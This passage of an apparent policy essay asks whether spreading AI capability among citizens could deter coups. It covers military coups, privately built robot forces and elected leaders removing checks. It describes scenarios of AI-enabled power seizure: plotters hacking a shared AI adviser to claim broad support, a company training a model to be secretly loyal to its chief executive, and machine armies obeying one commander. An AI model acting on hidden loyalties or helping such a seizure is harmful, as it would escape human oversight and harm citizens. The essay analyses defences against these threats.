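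Turkey's failed coup of 2016 is more directly relevant to citizens. As Singh advises, the rebels took over a major television station and broadcast to the nation. But the president was still free and addressed the country through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced them. Orbach concludes that plotters in a modern country can hardly hope to control all the news.

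Citizens' agents could make that even harder. If a broadcast claimed that every garrison had joined the coup, the agents could ask people living near each barracks within minutes whether any troops had left. An officer who learned that most units had stayed put would have less reason to give in.

Private messages may not be enough, though. Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019) quotes an interview in which Singh explains that a broadcast works because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. Social media don't create this shared knowledge, and neither would a million agents that each reassured one user. The agents would need to contribute to a single public count, which radio stations in several regions could read out at a fixed hour. The plotters would try to forge the count, so the stations would also need a way to verify it without the national network.

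### What rival armed forces achieve

Rulers who fear their own army often build up a second force, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police, to balance it. This is the closest precedent for using distributed power to prevent coups. Using data from many countries and sixteen case studies, De Bruin (2018) found in *Preventing Coups d'état* that rival forces make coup attempts less likely to succeed. She found that they do this mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it harder for the plotters to coordinate.

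However, rival forces do not seem to deter attempts. De Bruin says in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that they can even provoke coups by causing resentment in the regular army, and make any attempt more likely to turn into civil war. *Trading Coups for Civil War* (Powell, 2014) presents evidence of a similar trade-off across coup prevention in general.

In Capozza's model, making coups harder reduces the number of attempts and leaves their success rate unchanged. De Bruin instead finds a lower success rate and no fall in attempts. Angry soldiers may accept worse odds because they already expect to lose money and status to the rival force, which makes L smaller. Plotters may also misjudge their chances. Either way, a designer should not assume that a measure that would defeat many coups will also deter them.

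Rival forces work because people who would lose something definite under a new regime have a motive to resist it. Under a capability share, citizens whose compute the plotters would confiscate would have the same motive. But a cooperative with its own armed drones would be a rival force, and could bring the same resentment and risk of civil war.

A right to stop machines is less likely to start a battle. It could still provoke the army if it covered the data centres that soldiers rely on, since no general would want civilians to be able to switch off air defence. Exempting those data centres would avoid provoking the army, but then citizens could not stop the machines that matter most in a coup.

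### AI and the right to bear arms

Some American writers see the constitutional right to bear arms as a model for spreading AI. Boyle (2025), in *The Right to Bear Technology*, points out that the Second Amendment is the only one that grants a right to a specific technology. She describes the First Amendment, which protects free speech, as what Americans stand for and the Second as how they enforce it. She also argues that all technology is a kind of force. *AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, an issue of Open Source Defense's gun-rights newsletter, argues that dangerous technology should be in many hands because the benefits of spreading it will solve the problems.

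Boyle's examples mostly support a well-armed state rather than distributed capability. She recalls that the Department of Defense bought 72 per cent of all integrated circuits in 1965, and she urges technology companies to build for the national interest. This would help citizens resist a foreign invader, but not a president who commanded the weapons those companies had built.

Open Source Defense is closer to a capability share, since it argues that individuals should have a right to create, buy and possess AI. Its main precedent is the internet, which grew into a huge industry with little regulation. But an industry can enrich people without making their government harder to overthrow. The newsletter also reports a survey in which the share of people who ever carry a concealed gun rose from 24.3 per cent in December 2024 to 29.8 per cent. The survey doesn't measure whether guns have discouraged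 anyone from seizing power, and neither essay offers evidence that they have.

Research on uprisings provides only an indirect test. Chenoweth's figures show that armed campaigns have succeeded less often than unarmed ones, and the crowds that Orbach credits in Turkey won by surrounding tanks rather than outgunning them. But these cases include only struggles that had already begun, so they leave out any plotters whom civilian guns deterred from starting.

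A direct test would compare the number of coup attempts in countries with many privately owned guns and in otherwise similar countries with few. It would have to allow for people buying guns because they already feared disorder, and count the harms of gun ownership, including guns that reach the plotters. Until such a comparison supports the claim, a designer should treat deterrence by armed citizens as a possibility, not as an established benefit that distributed AI capability could also provide.

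Unlike a hosted AI agent, a rifle works in a power cut and does not depend on a provider. But it threatens only human soldiers, and a commander who loses a drone can send another. Plotters may need to hold only a few buildings and command posts to take power, so millions of citizens elsewhere, whether they had guns or AI, might trouble them much more once they tried to govern.

### A military coup

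Forethought describes several ways officers could use AI in a coup. In one, the army is still mostly human, but most officers take advice from the same AI system. A few plotters with advanced hacking tools break into the system and make it tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. This achieves the same thing as the radio broadcast Singh describes, and officers may more readily believe an adviser that has always been reliable.

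Citizens' capability could help in this case. Officers who also consulted a model from an unrelated provider would get a second opinion, and citizens' agents could supply reports from around the country. An open-weight model would be especially useful because the plotters could not change every copy at once. It would still need reliable outside news, since a model on an isolated computer would have no information about whether a distant regiment had mutinied.

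Citizens are in a much worse position if the army consists of machines that obey one commander. Colleagues' opinions don't influence such machines, so a truthful public count would not stop them. Davidson told Filan that a plotter might need only 10 per cent of the machines to be loyal if the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Citizens could not install their own agents on the remaining machines, because the government controls the hardware. Recalling compute from civilian data centres would not disarm robots that carried their own chips.

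Any protection would have to be built into the weapons before the coup began. Forethought suggests an emergency off-switch that people control remotely and that does not depend on the AI's judgement. It also suggests that the armed forces use weapons from several suppliers, built with AI from several developers, so that one hidden loyalty or software flaw could not affect all the weapons. More tentatively, it considers forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens.

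A designer could give citizens' representatives some of the keys to the off-switch for the army's weapons. This would probably do more to deter a military coup than giving everyone an AI agent, because it could disable the force the plotter needs. But foreign enemies would also want the keys, and the army would resist the idea if it thought it might lose its weapons during a war.

Shut-off rights over civilian data centres would also have to work quickly. In 1936 the Japanese army defeated the rebels in three days, and the Soviet coup of 1991 was over in about the same time. Machines on the thirty-day permits suggested earlier would probably run throughout such a crisis, so owners would need daily permits, despite the greater risk of accidental stoppages.

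Plotters could cut the networks, and people would immediately lose access to hosted agents on their phones. A town with a generator could keep its own agents running but could not exchange pledges with other towns, so nobody would know whether a quarter of all owners wanted to stop the machines. Towns could share the totals by local radio if they had practised using it. Daily permits would at least stop the machines without any pledges.

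### A privately built force

A company could threaten the state without controlling any of the state's weapons. In Forethought's scenario, an AI company replaces its employees with AI, invents years' worth of technology in months, and builds many factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones.

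Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to take over a country. He suggests this is because manufacturers have always needed soldiers to operate the weapons, and because a country usually has several suppliers, which would have to conspire. Building a private army has also required so many people for so long that somebody would notice. Autonomous weapons and robot factories could remove the need for those people, and one company could end up supplying most of the AI.

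Early detection matters most here, and citizens' agents could help by comparing a company's published plans with satellite photographs and its electricity use, land purchases and imports. But a factory for household robots might need the same motors and batteries as a factory for military ones. Forethought therefore wants governments to supervise factories according to what they could make, whatever their owners intend. Agents could tell inspectors where to look, but someone with legal authority would have to go inside.

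Widely held copies of models could also preserve evidence of a plot. A company might train its AI to be secretly loyal to its chief executive and then sell it to the armed forces. Davidson notes that the company would have to worry that someone might invent a better test for secret loyalty years later and run it on a stored copy. The company could lock up or delete its own copies, but not the copies of an open-weight model that other people had downloaded. If plotters expect such evidence to survive, the risk of discovery may deter them.

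For closed models, Forethought recommends taking a fingerprint as soon as training ends and storing it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights, so later tampering with the weights would change it. Citizens' cooperatives could store these codes for almost nothing and without giving anyone a dangerous capability. A fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when the company took it, or a model that the company never disclosed.

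Shut-off rights could slow the company while it was still building its force. If the design work needed ten months of computing, withdrawing a tenth of the machines would stretch it to about eleven months, and withdrawing half to twenty. An extra month helps only if police, soldiers or regulators can use it to stop the project. The company could avoid the delay by renting other machines or doing the work in data centres that it fully controlled.

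Once the company had enough drones to defeat the state's forces, citizens would not be able to bring them down using their models. A capability share could therefore help most by making it harder for the company to complete the build-up in secret, and would offer little protection afterwards.

### An elected leader who removes the checks

The third path can unfold gradually and mostly in the open. An elected leader can fill the courts and legislature with loyalists, prosecute opponents selectively, and replace officials with AI systems that follow his instructions. Davidson regards Venezuela as the clearest case of this happening without AI. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 many observers considered it authoritarian, and people could disagree about when it changed.

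This gradual pace would give citizens' agents years to examine tens of thousands of prosecutions and find out whether the government charged its opponents more often than its friends for similar conduct. They could also help small parties write legal challenges, or show voters how several dull administrative changes fitted together. A model some months behind the frontier might be good enough for most of this. But, as Davidson points out, an outsider's AI can only analyse and recommend. It has no legal authority to act inside an agency that the leader has automated.

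Detection also deters the leader less, because he is acting openly and claims to be acting lawfully. He risks little at each step, since if a court blocks one decree, he can try another. Suppose a successful step would gain him 10 and a failed one would lose him only 1. The threshold is then about a 9 per cent chance of success, so even steps that will probably fail are worth trying.

If a stoppage would harm citizens by 15 and each step toward a seizure of power would harm them by only 10, they will never find it worthwhile to respond to a single step. Ten steps could therefore harm them by 100 without provoking a stoppage. They might do better to agree in advance on a list of breaches and begin a stoppage after the third. The first attempt to disable the shut-off devices should trigger a stoppage on its own, since citizens might not be able to respond to a later one.

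Such a rule needs safeguards against misuse by the owners. If a quarter of them can stop the machines, people who have just lost a fair election could paralyse a lawful government. The scheme could require an independent court to confirm the breach, but an ambitious leader would try to take control of that court first. If no independent court remained, a higher threshold, perhaps half of owners, could apply instead. That would protect an elected government from a small faction, but it would also make a popular leader harder to resist.

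A leader who has already automated the army can ignore most of these measures. Davidson expects that such a leader would not need much violence. The leader could use drones to send demonstrators home, and could dismiss officials who refused to cooperate, until everyone understood that nobody could stop him. Citizens could best use a capability share against this path before the leader controls an automated force, while a lost election or a court order can still remove him.

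| Path | Where citizens' capability could help | What could defeat it | Most plausible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military coup | Contradicting false claims of victory; giving officers independent advice | Machines loyal to one commander; power and network cuts; slow shut-off rules | Deters or slows plotters who still need human officers |
| Privately built force | Spotting unusual purchases; preserving evidence of tampering; withdrawing compute | Innocent explanations; data centres that the company controls; a fast build-up | Raises the risk of discovery and causes some delay |
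| Elected leader who removes checks | Exposing patterns, bringing legal challenges and organising a stoppage | Many small steps; captured courts; repeal of the scheme; an automated army | Deters some steps and slows others while institutions still work |

### More holders can mean more plotters

Anyone with enough AI capability to resist a seizure of power may also have enough to attempt one. If three organisations each have a 5 per cent chance of seizing power within ten years, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14 per cent. If thirty organisations each have a 1 per cent chance, the combined chance is 26 per cent. Thirty would be as safe as three only if each had a chance of about 0.5 per cent.

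Diffusion can also produce more failed attempts. The 5 per cent figure might mean that each of the three holders has a 20 per cent chance of trying and succeeds in a quarter of attempts. The 1 per cent figure might mean that each of the thirty has a 10 per cent chance of trying and succeeds in a tenth of attempts. The chance of at least one attempt would then be 49 per cent with three holders and 96 per cent with thirty. Even a failed attempt can kill people or start a wider conflict, so a scheme that protects the government from overthrow may still leave the country more violent.

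But more holders can also watch and resist one another. If this lowered each of the thirty organisations' chances from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent, the combined chance would be about 9 per cent, lower than with three. Nobody has measured how strong this effect would be for AI, so a designer should not rely on it for the most dangerous capabilities.

The effect of adding holders also depends on whether they can act alone. Thirty people who each have part of a key can only use it together, but if each has a complete copy, any of them can use it alone. The earlier calculation, in which extra holders almost eliminated the risk of a seizure, assumed that any holder could block one, while the present calculation assumes that any holder could attempt one.

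An individual's share of compute adds almost no danger of this kind, because nobody can overthrow a government with 25 seconds of a large model's time each day. Pool managers, however, would be new potential plotters. If thirty regional cooperatives divided Colossus 2, each could run about 2,600 copies of a model that needed eight chips, and a manager could secretly use them all to find flaws in military software. Members should therefore be able to see how the chips are being used, and large jobs should need approval from several people.

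### Slowing and reversing a seizure

A delay is useful if somebody can use it to act. In Tokyo, three days gave wavering generals time to abandon the rebels. In Moscow in 1991, Boris Yeltsin's supporters convinced the public and the army that the plotters were weak and losing soldiers. The plotters called off their attack on parliament because they doubted that their troops would obey. If machines did the fighting, a delay would help only if a court, a loyal commander or a foreign ally could still act against the people controlling the machines.

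Whether citizens can reverse a coup depends on what the new rulers need from them. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that eventually handed power back to a more democratic government because discontent was so widespread. Rulers whose machines did the work could ignore such discontent, so citizens would need to control something those rulers could not quickly replace.

Distributed compute could help deter a seizure of power if the machines stayed off until their owners approved a restart. Those seizing power could try to force the owners to approve, or build new data centres. They would find it harder if many people in different regions had to approve, and if some of the compute was abroad. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many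 parties within and between them. Those seizing power could not cut the power to a server in another country, although they might cut the cables that connected people to it. The host government could also switch the server off, so citizens would depend somewhat less on their own state but more on a foreign one.

A good chance of reversal could help to deter a coup, even if reversal were not certain. A plotter who would gain 100 from success and lose 50 from failure can expect to benefit on average if the chance of success is above one third. If there were a 50 per cent chance that citizens would later undo a successful coup and leave the plotter no better off than before, success would be worth only 50 on average. The threshold would rise to one half, and a 45 per cent chance of success would no longer be enough. Citizens could make the prospect of reversal more believable by publishing the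 results of their shut-off drills and the size of the fund that would support them while the machines stood idle.
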